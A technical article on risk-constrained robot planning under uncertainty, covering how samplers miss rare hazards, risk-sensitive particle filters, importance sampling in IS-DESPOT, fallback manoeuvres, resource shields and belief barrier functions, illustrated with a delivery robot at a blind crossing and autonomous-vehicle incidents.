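|---|---|---|---|
| RAO* | Discrete states, actions and observations | Total risk within the limit if the search finishes | Tree grows rapidly with the horizon; needs good heuristics |
| HILP | As RAO*, plus actions of different lengths | Total risk within the limit if the search finishes | A series of integer programs; about six to eight steps in tests |
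| RAMCP | Discrete, with observable rewards | Upper bound on the lowest achievable risk whenever the search stops | Nearly complete search when the limit is low |
| Vulcan | Visible states, more than 10¹³ in one test | Total risk within the limit if every reachable safe history passes the test | Many simulated runs, but no heuristics |
| Zhitnikov and Indelman's search | Continuous states, actions and observations | Every belief in the tree so far meets the threshold | A particle update and two checks for each new belief |
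| ConstrainedZero | Continuous states and observations, long horizons | None for a finite search with a trained network | Extensive training in advance, then a search at each step |

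## Making sure the planner considers unlikely hazards

A planner compares an estimate of cost or risk with a budget, and most planners make that estimate from samples. They sample states to represent the belief and sample futures to search ahead. If no sample contains a collision, the estimated risk is zero, which satisfies any budget.

At the blind crossing, driving straight through has a collision risk of 0.005, five times the limit of 0.001. The probability that 100 simulations of driving straight through contain no collision is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61 percent. If the robot drives straight through when its 100 simulations contain no collision, and otherwise looks first, which has a risk of 0.0005, its true risk is 0.61 × 0.005 + 0.39 × 0.0005, or about 0.0032, more than three times the limit.

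Small samples can also make a safe action look dangerous. One collision in 100 simulations gives an estimated risk of 0.01, ten times the limit. Looking first has a true risk of only 0.0005, but about 5 percent of the time its 100 simulations will include a collision, and the planner will reject an action it should accept.

The belief can also miss unlikely hazards. After the robot looks and sees nobody, the probability of a hidden person is 0.00101. A belief of 500 particles contains no hidden person about 60 percent of the time, and the planner then computes zero risk for driving on, however many futures it simulates. If one particle contains a person, the computed risk is 0.001, about twice the true value. If two do, the computed risk is 0.002, and the robot is not allowed to drive on.

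The loss can be permanent. If people behind the wall stand still, the simulator never turns an empty crossing into an occupied one, so later updates cannot restore the possibility that someone is there. If the robot then looks again and sees somebody, the update fails because every particle has an empty crossing and this sensor never reports a person who is not there, so all the weights are zero.

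### How many samples a small probability needs

Suppose an action has failure probability p and the planner runs m independent simulations. The number of failures has mean mp and variance mp(1 − p). Dividing by m gives the estimated probability, which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ m). As a fraction of p, this is:

relative error = √( (1 − p) ÷ (mp) ) ≈ 1 ÷ √(mp)

The product mp is the expected number of failures in the sample, so a relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures. That takes roughly 20,000 simulations at a risk of 0.005 and 200,000 at 0.0005. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) derives the same approximation to explain why simple sampling is too slow for small collision probabilities.

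A planner needs less precision when the true risk is far from the limit. For the action of looking first, about 8,000 simulations are enough to put the estimated risk two standard errors below the limit of 0.001. But the planner needs such an estimate for every action it considers, often several times a second. If the limit and the risk were both a thousand times smaller, each estimate would take a thousand times as many simulations.

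### Keeping dangerous states in the belief

An ordinary particle filter puts most of its particles where the probability is high. When it resamples, it discards particles with low weights and copies those with high weights (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). *Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers* (Dearden, Willeke and colleagues, 2004) explains that faults on a Mars rover are so improbable that a fault state may contain no particles. The filter then treats that state as impossible, even though faults are the most important states to detect.

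Recent safety methods still depend on these particles. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) keeps a robot safe by limiting the total weight of the particles in a failure set, so a hazard that no particle represents adds nothing to that total.

It is harmful to lose particles in which the robot is still safe but its next action could cause a failure. Discarding particles in which the robot has already failed, as Zhitnikov and Indelman do, does not cause this problem.

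Thrun, Langford and Verma (2001), in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, proposed keeping particles in proportion to probability times the cost of losing track of a state:

share of particles at state s ∝ r(s) × b(s)

Here r(s) is that cost. The method changes an ordinary particle filter in two ways. It draws the initial particles from r(s) b(s) instead of b(s), and when a particle moves from s to s′, it multiplies the particle's usual weight by r(s′) ÷ r(s). Dividing by r(s) cancels the factor from earlier steps, and multiplying by r(s′) applies the new one.

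To calculate r, Thrun and colleagues model a robot that either knows its state well or has lost track of it. The robot takes the best action in the first condition and something between a random action and the worst possible one in the second. At each step, it has a small chance of switching conditions. A standard planning algorithm computes the expected future cost for both conditions, and r(s) is the difference, which is small in an empty corridor and large beside a staircase.

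Suppose that, at the crossing, r is 100 if a person is there and 1 if nobody is. After the robot looks and sees nobody, about 46 of the 500 particles (9 percent) contain a person. The planner has to divide each particle's weight by r(s) before treating these proportions as probabilities, or it would overestimate the risk about 90-fold. The division restores the probability of 0.00101, with a sampling error of about 15 percent instead of 141 percent.

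### Tests on an indoor robot and a rover

Thrun and colleagues tested their filter with data from Pearl, a robot that assisted residents of a care facility in Pennsylvania. Pearl's sensors detected obstacles only at a height of 34 cm, so it was not allowed to cross certain boundaries in a cluttered dining room, where it might have hurt someone. In each test, the researchers changed the robot's position in the data without giving the filter the new position, which it then had to infer from sensor readings.

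| Measure | Ordinary filter | Risk-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed to recover at location A | 120 | 89.3 |
| Readings needed to recover at location B | 301 | 203 |
| Readings needed to recover at location C | 63.2 | 53.2 |
| Boundary violations after a move | 96.1 | 57.4 |

The risk-sensitive filter reduced violations by 40 percent, with almost no extra computation, for a simple planner that always assumed the most likely position. The recovery times come from three locations, all in high-risk areas where this filter concentrates its particles, so they do not show how much slower it might be elsewhere.

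The other test used a simulation of the Hyperion rover. One wheel jammed against a rock at step 17 and came free, and another wheel's gear broke at step 30. With 100 particles, the risk-sensitive filter identified both faults. The ordinary filter lagged slightly even with 100,000, and with smaller sets its most likely state was always "normal", according to Dearden and colleagues. A few particles jumped to fault states, but usually to the wrong fault, so they soon disappeared. The researchers set the risk function by hand for this test, so it shows how much a good risk function can help but not how easily a designer can find one.

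Dearden and colleagues also tried grouping similar faults. On a six-wheeled rover, a fault in any wheel on the right side has much the same effect on motion, so one particle can represent all three faults until there is enough evidence to tell them apart. With few particles, this gave a more accurate belief than the ordinary filter.

### More recent repairs

Newer work mostly tries to make the whole belief more accurate. *Rao Blackwellized POMDP Planning* discusses particle deprivation, the gradual loss of variety in a particle set, and lists particle injection among the remedies. Injection adds new particles during operation, which can restore a lost hazard only if the rule for drawing them produces that hazard often enough.

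*Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) improves belief updates during the search by moving particles in stages towards states that fit the new observation. This helps when an observation is surprising. It helps less with the person at the crossing, because the robot expects to see nobody, and even a more accurate belief includes the hidden person in only about one particle in a thousand.

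For a hazard that is either present or absent, a designer can avoid sampling. The robot can store the exact probability that a person is present, update it with Bayes' rule, and use particles only for quantities such as its own position. This becomes difficult when there are many hazards, because the number of combinations doubles with each added hazard.

### People the sensors cannot see

A planner that represents only the people its sensors have detected will not slow down for someone hidden behind a parked car. The designer can fix this by adding a possible person to the state for each area the sensors cannot cover, with a probability of being there and a range of speeds. Some simulated futures then include a person stepping out, and a slower approach scores better in those futures. The planner updates the probability as the vehicle moves and its sensors begin to cover the gaps between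 parked cars.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026 involved this kind of hazard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its vehicle had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, as Santa Monica Next reported in *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026).

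The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened its own investigation into whether the vehicle was cautious enough given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of other children (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Neither document describes the assumptions used in the vehicle's planner about the gaps between the stopped cars, so the collision is not evidence that the planner's samples missed the child.

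Speed matters a lot in such cases. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph, not counting the delay before the brakes act.

The regulator's question also shows why the probability of a hidden person should depend on time and place. Suppose a person is behind the wall at the delivery robot's crossing five times as often as usual when children are arriving at school. Looking first has a risk of 0.0025 at that time, which is over the limit. A planner that used the usual probability of 0.01 would still calculate a risk of 0.0005 and accept the plan.

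*RCSP* (2026) plans for a robot among moving obstacles whose speed, intention or recent movement may be hidden. The robot keeps several hypotheses about how nearby obstacles move and updates their probabilities from what it observes. It then samples short futures from all of the hypotheses and scores each action by its CVaR. In the experiments, the update includes a safeguard to keep a few noisy readings from driving the probability of all but one hypothesis to almost zero. That would have the same effect as losing the particles for a hazard.

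### Importance sampling

Even an exact belief leaves the search with a sampling problem, because a simulation that starts from it will contain a person only one time in a hundred. Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often and gives each one less weight. Let p(s) be the true probability of a case, q(s) the probability with which the planner draws it, and f(s) the cost that follows. The expected cost is:

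Σₛ f(s) p(s) = Σₛ f(s) × [p(s) ÷ q(s)] × q(s)

The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from q. The planner can therefore sample from q, multiply each cost by the weight p(s) ÷ q(s), and take the mean. The estimate is correct on average as long as every case that contributes to the cost has nonzero probability under q.

Suppose the planner puts a person behind the wall in half of its simulations. Each simulation with a person then has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. If the robot drives straight through, a quarter of all simulations end in a collision, and each collision contributes 0.02, so the average is still 0.005. The variance of a single result is 0.25 × 0.02² − 0.005² = 0.000075, about 66 times smaller than the 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975 for ordinary sampling.

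When the robot looks first, a collision also requires the sensor to miss the person, which it does one time in ten. The planner can draw these misses more often too, for example half the time, and multiply the weight by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 whenever it draws one.

| Sampling method | Simulations for 10% error, driving straight through | Simulations for 10% error, looking first |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 19,900 | 199,900 |
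| A person half the time | 300 | 3,900 |
| A person half the time, and half of looks at a person miss | 300 | 700 |

If the cost of each case were known exactly, the best sampling distribution q would be proportional to f(s) p(s), and a single sample would give the right answer. But calculating that q requires the expected cost, which the planner is trying to find. Janson and colleagues note that there is no general method for choosing a good sampling distribution.

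### IS-DESPOT

In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2016) applied importance sampling to tree search with hidden states. They knew of no earlier use of it in robot planning under uncertainty, although Janson and colleagues had used it to estimate collision probabilities a year earlier.

Their planner, IS-DESPOT, builds on DESPOT, which draws a fixed number K of scenarios at each decision. Each scenario has a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event. DESPOT simulates every sequence of actions under the same K scenarios, so its tree contains only the observations that these scenarios produce. It then picks the plan with the highest average reward after subtracting a small penalty for complexity, because complicated plans might fit the sampled scenarios too closely. IS-DESPOT draws the scenarios from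 q and weights each one by the product of p ÷ q over all its steps.

The planner needs a q before it starts. In a longer version of the paper, Luo and colleagues run ordinary DESPOT 50,000 times in simulation and group the states by a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. For each group they record the mean and variance of the total reward that followed, and then set:

q(s) ∝ p(s) × √( mean² + variance )

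The variance is there because a state whose outcomes vary widely needs more samples even if its average outcome is unremarkable.

One test, AsymmetricTiger, closely resembles the blind crossing. A tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability 0.01 and otherwise behind the left. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, but opening the right-hand door when the tiger is behind it gives −10,000. Listening gives −1 and is correct 85 percent of the time. In the preliminary runs, the total reward had a mean of 4.36 and a variance of 7.34 when the tiger was on the left, and a mean of −65.84 and a variance of about 567,000 when it was on the right. The formula gives weights of 0.99 × 5.1 for the left and 0.01 × 756 for the right, so IS-DESPOT puts the tiger on the right in 60 percent of its scenarios.

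With 500 scenarios, the average reward was 3.70 for IS-DESPOT and −2.20 for DESPOT. IS-DESPOT was already close to the optimum with 32 scenarios. A likely reason for DESPOT's lower reward is that listening makes the hazard even rarer. After one report that the tiger is on the left, the probability that it is on the right falls to 0.0018. Opening the right-hand door still loses almost 8 on average, but there is a 41 percent chance that none of 500 ordinary scenarios has the tiger there, in which case the door appears safe.

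### Where importance sampling helped

Luo and colleagues compared the planners on four more tasks, with one second of planning per step. Dividing the weights by their sum to normalise them introduces a small bias but often makes the estimate steadier.

| Task | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsymmetricTiger | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
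| Demining | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| RockSample | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman (partially observable Pac-Man) | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

In the aircraft task, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000. The improvement is clear only with normalised weights, because the confidence intervals of the other two versions overlap. In the demining task, a robot searches a 10 by 10 field in which each cell holds a mine with probability 0.05, and stepping on a mine carries a penalty of 1,000. IS-DESPOT scored better mainly because it hit fewer mines. RockSample has no rare disaster, and importance sampling made little difference there.

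The Pocman results show that intuition alone may not produce a good q. Luo and colleagues first tried a q that raised the ghosts' chance of chasing the player by the same amount at every distance. With normalised weights, it scored 317.02, no better than ordinary DESPOT. A learned q, in which the increase depended on distance, scored 326.92.

They also ran both planners on a small self-driving vehicle on a university plaza, with 100 scenarios per decision. Earlier near-collisions had three main causes that DESPOT failed to sample: pedestrians who suddenly changed direction, several failed attempts to slow down in a row, and distracted people who walked straight into the vehicle. The researchers had too little driving data to learn q, so they raised the probability of these events by hand. In a staged scene, a pedestrian walked towards a shop and then turned towards a garage. The vehicle had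 already accelerated under DESPOT and needed an emergency stop, while under IS-DESPOT it had kept a steady speed and slowed down in time.

A simulation of 15,000 runs per planner gave stronger evidence. IS-DESPOT's collision rate was about a quarter of DESPOT's, with similar travel times. Raising the collision penalty did little to reduce the collision rate, perhaps because the planner seldom samples collisions and the penalty only affects plans whose sampled scenarios include one. In that case, a stricter safety budget would also have little effect.

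### From penalties to cost budgets

All of these tests subtract a penalty from the reward instead of limiting cost. The same weighting works unchanged with a cost limit, because a constrained planner can multiply each simulated run's cost by the run's weight, average the results, and compare that average with the budget.

The choice of q is harder to carry over to a constrained problem. In AsymmetricTiger, the penalty of 10,000 directs samples towards the dangerous door. A constrained problem has no such penalty in its reward, so a q learned from reward would largely ignore the hazard, and the designer should learn q from cost instead. But the best samples for estimating cost can be poor for estimating reward. At the crossing, only simulations with a person can end in a collision, while the 99 percent of cases without a person determine most of the average delay. A constrained planner therefore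 needs either two sets of samples or a compromise, such as including a person in half the simulations.

The guarantee also needs more work, because Luo and colleagues prove that a plan's true reward is unlikely to fall far below its estimate, while a budget requires a bound on how far the true cost can rise above its estimate. In practice, a planner can add a margin to the estimated cost. With 700 simulations of looking first, drawn as in the last row of the crossing table, the estimate is about 0.0005 with a standard error of 0.00005. Adding two standard errors gives 0.0006, which is still within the limit.

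Janson and colleagues use importance sampling with a hard limit on collision probability. Their planner finds a good path around the obstacles, then estimates the probability that a robot following it will collide, along with the error in that estimate. It compares the estimate with the target and plans again, treating the obstacles as larger if the risk is too high or smaller if it is too low. The method assumes linear motion and normally distributed noise, and it chooses a path with automatic corrections instead of a full policy that responds to observations.

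*Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025) tests a version of importance sampling on a robot whose surroundings and position are both uncertain. The robot picks the lowest-cost path with a safety probability of at least 0.95 and stops if no path qualifies. In 100 trials with a billion hypotheses, the paper's version gave the most accurate results. However, the permitted failure probability of 0.05 is 50 times larger than a budget of 0.001, so this is limited evidence that the method would work for such a budget.

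### Costly branches that the search never adds

Planners for continuous observations can also miss a hazard because progressive widening limits how many branches a node can have. A node with N visits can gain a new branch only while it has at most kNᵅ branches, where k and α are settings. With k = 2 and α = 0.25, a node visited 10,000 times has only about 20 branches, and nearly all of its simulations reuse them.

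Suppose the robot has the microphone described earlier, which picks up footsteps on 2 percent of crossings. The risk of driving on is 0.04 when it picks up footsteps and 0.0002 when it doesn't. About 200 of 10,000 separate simulations would include footsteps. But if the search has only 20 branches, there is a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) that none of them includes footsteps, and the planner then estimates the risk of driving on at 0.0002 instead of 0.001. If one branch does include footsteps and the search visits all branches equally, the estimate is 0.0022, which is too high. Jamgochian and colleagues list missed high-cost branches as a limitation of their constrained planners.

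Widening can also reduce the number of particles that represent the belief inside the tree. In CPOMCP-DPW, the simplest of the three planners, each observation branch after the first step holds a single particle, which is one possible state. The search treats that state as certain, so it estimates zero risk for a branch whose particle has an empty crossing. This planner's average reward on LightDark was −6.5, well below those of the other two, which keep several particles per branch.

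A designer who knows which observations signal danger can make the search always include them as branches, weighted by their true probabilities. Without this, more search time helps only slowly, because with α = 0.25, doubling the number of branches requires 16 times as many visits.

### Weights over long horizons, and hazards outside the model

A scenario's weight is a product over all its steps, so it can grow very quickly. Suppose a hazard has a 0.01 chance of appearing at each step and the planner raises this to 0.5. Each step without the hazard then multiplies the weight by 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. A run with no hazard has a weight of about 926 after ten steps and more than 850,000 after 20. The ten-step run has a true probability of about 90 percent, but the planner draws it only once in 1,024 attempts on average. In the theorem by Luo and colleagues, the error term grows in proportion to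 the largest possible weight, so the number of scenarios has to grow just as fast to compensate.

A gentler increase avoids most of this. If the planner raises the hazard's probability to 0.05 per step, the hazard appears in 40 percent of ten-step runs instead of 10 percent, and the largest weight for an uneventful run is only 1.5. Drawing half of all runs entirely from the true probabilities also limits the weights. The weight then becomes p ÷ (½p + ½q), which cannot exceed 2, however long the run is.

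That second safeguard also helps if a learned q doesn't adequately cover a rare event. An event with a probability of 0.00001 per run has a 61 percent chance of never appearing in 50,000 preliminary simulations, and a q learned from those simulations may give it too little weight or none. Drawing some runs from the true probabilities keeps the estimate correct on average, although the event will still seldom appear in them.

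Sampling cannot correct errors in the model. If people stand behind the wall ten times as often as the model assumes, importance sampling gives a precise estimate of the wrong risk. If the model contains pedestrians but no cyclists, a cyclist has p = 0, so no simulation includes one. Even if the designer added cyclists to q, simulations with cyclists would have a weight of zero and would add nothing to the estimated risk. The designer has to find such hazards elsewhere, for example in records of near-collisions, and estimate the finished robot's failure rate from data that don't come from the model.

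## Providing a safe fallback during operation

Even a planner that tracks its budget correctly can have no acceptable action available. The search may run out of time, the risk of every action may exceed the remaining budget, or an observation may suddenly change the belief. The robot still has to do something at the next step, so the designer should decide in advance what that will be.

### Choosing a response

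The robot is safer if it has a default action ready before the search starts and replaces it only with an action that has passed the safety check. Otherwise, if time runs out, it might take the action that looks best so far, even though the risk estimate for that action may come from only a handful of samples. At the blind crossing, the default is to wait on the pavement.

Waiting there has no risk in the model, but it doesn't deliver the parcel. Suppose the robot's remaining budget is 0.0002. Looking once and then crossing has a risk of 0.0005, which is too high. If the robot looks twice and the sensor's misses are independent, the risk falls to 0.01 × 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.00005, but this takes another 5 seconds. Gathering information is therefore a good response to a small budget, unless both looks miss the person for the same reason, such as a dirty lens.

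A robot may not have enough of its safety budget left to retreat. The robot that used its whole budget on the first two of ten crossings would have to cross both again to get home, with a risk of 0.0005 per crossing even if it looked first. It does better to stay where it is and call a person, who can collect it or authorise more risk. Calling only helps if the robot can wait safely for the answer.

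If a new observation contradicts every particle in the robot's belief, any risk calculated from those particles is meaningless. The robot should then slow down or stop where that is safe, spread its particles over all the plausible states, and take another observation.

A robot halfway across a road may have no safe option left. Suppose a cyclist appears and the collision risk is 0.004 for stopping, 0.006 for reversing and 0.002 for driving on. All three exceed a limit of 0.001, so the robot should drive on, the least risky action. It should also record that it exceeded the limit, because frequent violations mean that the planner keeps sending it into places without a safe way out.

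Stopping can be the worst choice. On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi became stranded on trolley tracks at a crossing in downtown San Diego, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through a gate arm to clear the tracks. A rule against touching any object would have kept it on the tracks. The planner by Huang and colleagues reserves enough risk for an emergency stop after each action, but on a railway crossing the risk must be reserved for a manoeuvre that gets the vehicle off the tracks.

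### COBeTS: manoeuvres with their own budgets

A robot can safely interrupt its search if every available action already fits the budget. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in COBeTS, a planner that searches over ready-made manoeuvres, called options, instead of single movements. Each option has a condition for starting, a controller that steers the robot, and a condition for ending. At the crossing, one option could be to look, wait for anyone in view to leave, and then cross.

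COBeTS uses the same kind of penalty-based tree search as CPFT-DPW, but each branch covers a whole manoeuvre. The tree in the earlier example had 64 million branches after six steps. If each choice branched as widely as before, two three-step manoeuvres would cover the same period with 400 branches.

COBeTS assigns each manoeuvre the whole remaining budget, which it updates by the same rule as Ho and colleagues. If the expected cost of every available manoeuvre stays within its assigned budget, so does the expected cost of the one the search returns, however many simulations it runs. More simulations improve the reward. An ordinary search that weighs cost against reward, by contrast, needs time to find the right weight.

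This condition is demanding because the assigned budget can fall to zero. On the ten-crossing route, looking and then crossing no longer qualifies once the remaining budget is below 0.0005, so the designer has to supply an option that uses none of the budget, such as waiting on the pavement. The guarantee also covers only the expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the budget.

Jamgochian and colleagues tested COBeTS in simulation on LightDark, carbon storage and two versions of Roomba. In Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with an uncertain starting position has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. The robot senses only collisions with walls in one version and measures the distance to the wall ahead in the other. The budget was 0.000001 for carbon storage and 0.1 for the other tasks.

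| Task | COBeTS: reward | COBeTS: cost | CPFT-DPW: reward | CPFT-DPW: cost | CPOMCPOW: reward | CPOMCPOW: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 68.6 | 0.027 | 5.9 | 0.000 | −9.2 | 0.032 |
| Carbon storage | 3.40 | 0.000 | 1.50 | 0.000 | 1.51 | 0.00001 |
| Roomba, bumps only | 5.73 | 0.038 | −4.76 | 0.036 | −3.76 | 0.000 |
| Roomba, distance sensor | 5.23 | 0.020 | −4.57 | 0.000 | −4.55 | 0.000 |

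On both Roomba tasks, the other planners could not search far enough ahead to find their position and then reach the goal, so they wandered. The lead on LightDark is probably smaller than it looks, since CPFT-DPW earned 51.9 in the earlier test of that task. On the bumps-only task, the margin of error on COBeTS's cost was as large as the cost itself, as would happen if one run out of 50 had incurred all of it.

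A separate LightDark test checked the guarantee directly. The robot could choose only between driving to the goal and two cautious ways of finding its position, all of which fitted the budget at the start. COBeTS met the constraint even with very few simulated runs per decision, while CPFT-DPW met it only with a longer search. The main weakness is that somebody has to write the manoeuvres and work out how much of the safety budget each one uses.

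### A shield against running out of charge

A shield is a component that blocks actions that could lead to a violation, even if the planner rates them highly. In *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023) compute a shield in advance for robots that must never exhaust a resource such as battery charge. In their model, each action uses a known whole number of units of charge, and a charger refills the battery completely. The robot can read its charge and recognise a charger, but may not know its own exact location.

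The shield ignores probabilities and tracks only the belief support, the set of states the robot could be in. For each support and action, it stores the lowest charge at which the robot can take the action and still be guaranteed to eventually reach its goal without running out. Suppose a move uses 2 units and the robot then ends up in one of two streets, 3 or 6 units from the nearest charger. The threshold is 8 units, even if the probability of ending up in the farther street is one in a million.

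Ajdarów and colleagues calculate these thresholds by converting the problem into one with visible states, which a fast algorithm can solve. Each new state pairs a belief support with a guess at the robot's true state. The conversion alone is too optimistic. If two places look identical but need different actions, a planner that can see the guess will always choose correctly, but the real robot can't. The algorithm therefore stops counting chargers from which the robot has no safe way to its goal, then recalculates, and repeats this until no such chargers remain.

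They then add the shield to POMCP, restricting it to permitted actions in the search tree, in the random continuations beyond the tree, and in the final decision. The shield tracks the set of possible states separately from POMCP's particles, so it still protects the robot when the particles for an unlikely position disappear.

The tests included a version of Tiger in which listening uses energy, an underwater vehicle drifting in currents, and an electric car in Manhattan whose consumption depends on hidden traffic conditions. Each planner ran 1,000 times on Tiger and 100 times on each of the other tasks.

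| Task | Shielded: never ran out | Shielded: reached goal | Unshielded: never ran out | Unshielded: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, less reliable hearing | 100% | 57.3% | 86.8% | 48.5% |
| Underwater vehicle, 8 by 8 grid | 100% | 98% | 61% | 60% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 by 20 grid | 100% | 87% | 6% | 5% |
| Manhattan | 100% | 50% | 99% | 56% |

Ajdarów and colleagues attribute the Manhattan result to a fast route that the shield forbids because it carries a small risk of running out. This explanation is plausible, but a gap of six percentage points is within sampling error for 100 runs.

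The number of possible supports can double with each extra state. Computing the Manhattan shield for 22,434 states still took only 65 seconds, probably because only traffic is hidden there. Computing the shield for the 20 by 20 grid took more than eight minutes. Each decision on that grid took another 34 seconds, mostly because POMCP itself was slow.

### Barrier functions over beliefs

Battery use comes in whole units, but a moving robot must adjust its speed and direction continuously. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, add a filter that changes an unsafe control only as much as needed to make it safe. The filter uses a barrier function h(x), which is positive at safe positions and negative in the forbidden area. In their version of LightDark, the forbidden area starts at 10, so h(x) = 10 − x.

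The filter limits how fast the robot can approach the boundary, and the limit shrinks with h. In a simplified example where the limit is 2h units per second, the robot at position 9 has an h of 1 and a limit of 2 units per second. The filter therefore reduces a requested speed of 5 to 2 and leaves a requested speed of 1 unchanged. Because the robot doesn't know its exact position, the filter applies the rule to many particles and finds the permitted control closest to the requested one. This is a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, that a computer can solve many times a second.

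One stray particle near the boundary could block all movement, so the filter must be able to ignore some particles. Conformal prediction gives the number it may ignore without assuming a shape for the belief. Given N independent samples, a new value from the same source is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the sorted order. The new value is therefore no larger than the sample in place ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ with probability at least 1 − δ. With 999 particles and δ = 0.01, that is place 990, so the filter must protect 990 particles and may ignore the nine in the most danger. The method needs at least (1 − δ) ÷ δ particles, which is 99 for δ = 0.01 and 999 for δ = 0.001.

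Each particle's score depends on its lowest value of h since the last measurement, so the result covers the whole interval between measurements. Over M intervals, the probability of staying safe is at least (1 − δ)ᴹ. To limit the probability of failure over the mission to Δ, the designer sets δ = 1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/M).

This guarantee weakens quickly as the run gets longer. At five measurements a second, a ten-second run has 50 intervals, so δ = 0.01 per interval guarantees safety over the whole run with a probability of only 0.605. Raising that to 0.999 would need about 50,000 particles. The guarantee also requires that the optimisation has a solution at every moment, that the particles are independent draws from the true belief, and that the barrier function would work if the state were visible. It further assumes that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe, which rules out the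 kind of sudden shift that calls for a fallback.

### Results in simulation and on a floating platform

Vahs and colleagues combine the filter with one controller that steers towards the goal and another that gathers information. They ran 100 simulations on each of two tasks. In one, Antenna, the robot senses only its distance from an antenna. The table shows the constrained solvers with planning steps of 0.1 seconds.

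| Controller | LightDark: stayed safe | LightDark: safe and reached goal | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: safe and reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 86% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| CPFT-DPW | 79% | 56% | 99% | 0% |
| Steering and filter | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| Steering and information gathering | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| All three parts | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The filter kept the robot safe, but on Antenna the robot seldom reached the goal unless it also gathered information. The comparison with the constrained solvers is less fair because they were solving a different problem. They limit expected cost, and Vahs and colleagues gave them costs and rewards based on distance.

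The hardware tests used a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness in two dimensions. It estimated its position by bumping into walls, using a filter with 8,000 particles that ran 50 times a second. In one test, it bumped into the top wall to reduce its uncertainty, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped again before stopping at a repair station. In another, it made two runs from different positions with the same initial belief, and needed one bump in the first and three in the second. These few runs show that the method works in real time on a physical robot, but not how often it fails. They also did not include the constrained solvers.

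### Every run, the average or a stated probability

An operator should not add these guarantees together as if they were the same kind of promise.

| Design | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Resource shield | No run exhausts the battery | A complete list of possible events and correct consumption figures |
| COBeTS | Expected cost stays within the budget | Manoeuvres that always fit their assigned budgets |
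| Barrier filter | A run stays safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴹ | Representative particles, a solvable optimisation and no sudden shift |

Even the guarantee for every run holds only within the model. If roadworks raise the consumption on a street from the modeled 3 units to 5, the resource shield will still let a robot with 3 units enter it.

### Shields that trust a faulty belief

On 26 October 2026, a Starship delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus braked sharply and collided with it, and up to nine people were hurt as standing passengers fell. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports the company's explanation that the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. To prevent this, a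 shield that forbade crossing on red would have needed evidence separate from the robot's reading of the signal, such as the movement of traffic. A limit on contact between robots and people would not have covered these injuries.

Accounts differ on what the robot did after the collision. The city's transport company said the robot left the scene, which may be an offence, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship said the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. A fallback used after a collision therefore has to meet legal duties as well as reduce risk.

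A shield can allow for perception errors if the designer has measured them. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled data to calculate a range for each error rate, then track every belief consistent with those ranges. The shield permits an action only if its probability of being safe is high enough under every one of these beliefs. In their example, an action is safe in only one of two states, and the probability of that state lies between 0.538 and 0.871. A shield that requires 0.6 blocks the action because the probability could be as low as 0.538, whereas using the midpoints of the error-rate ranges would give 0.727 and permit it.

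Suppose the sensor at the blind crossing missed 10 people in 100 trials. The standard 95 percent range for its miss rate reaches 0.176, so looking first has a risk of at most 0.00088 and remains admissible. With 2 misses in 20 trials, the estimated rate is the same but the range reaches 0.317. The risk could then be 0.0016, so the shield would not let the robot cross. More trials would solve this, but only if they matched the conditions of use, since daytime trials don't establish the error rate at night.

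### Shields that stop the task

A shield that ignores probabilities would stop the robot at the blind crossing, for the same reason that a limit on every run would. Scarbro and Mangal find that such shields can be too cautious to use. Their method takes probabilities into account, but the version with a guarantee is too slow for their largest models.

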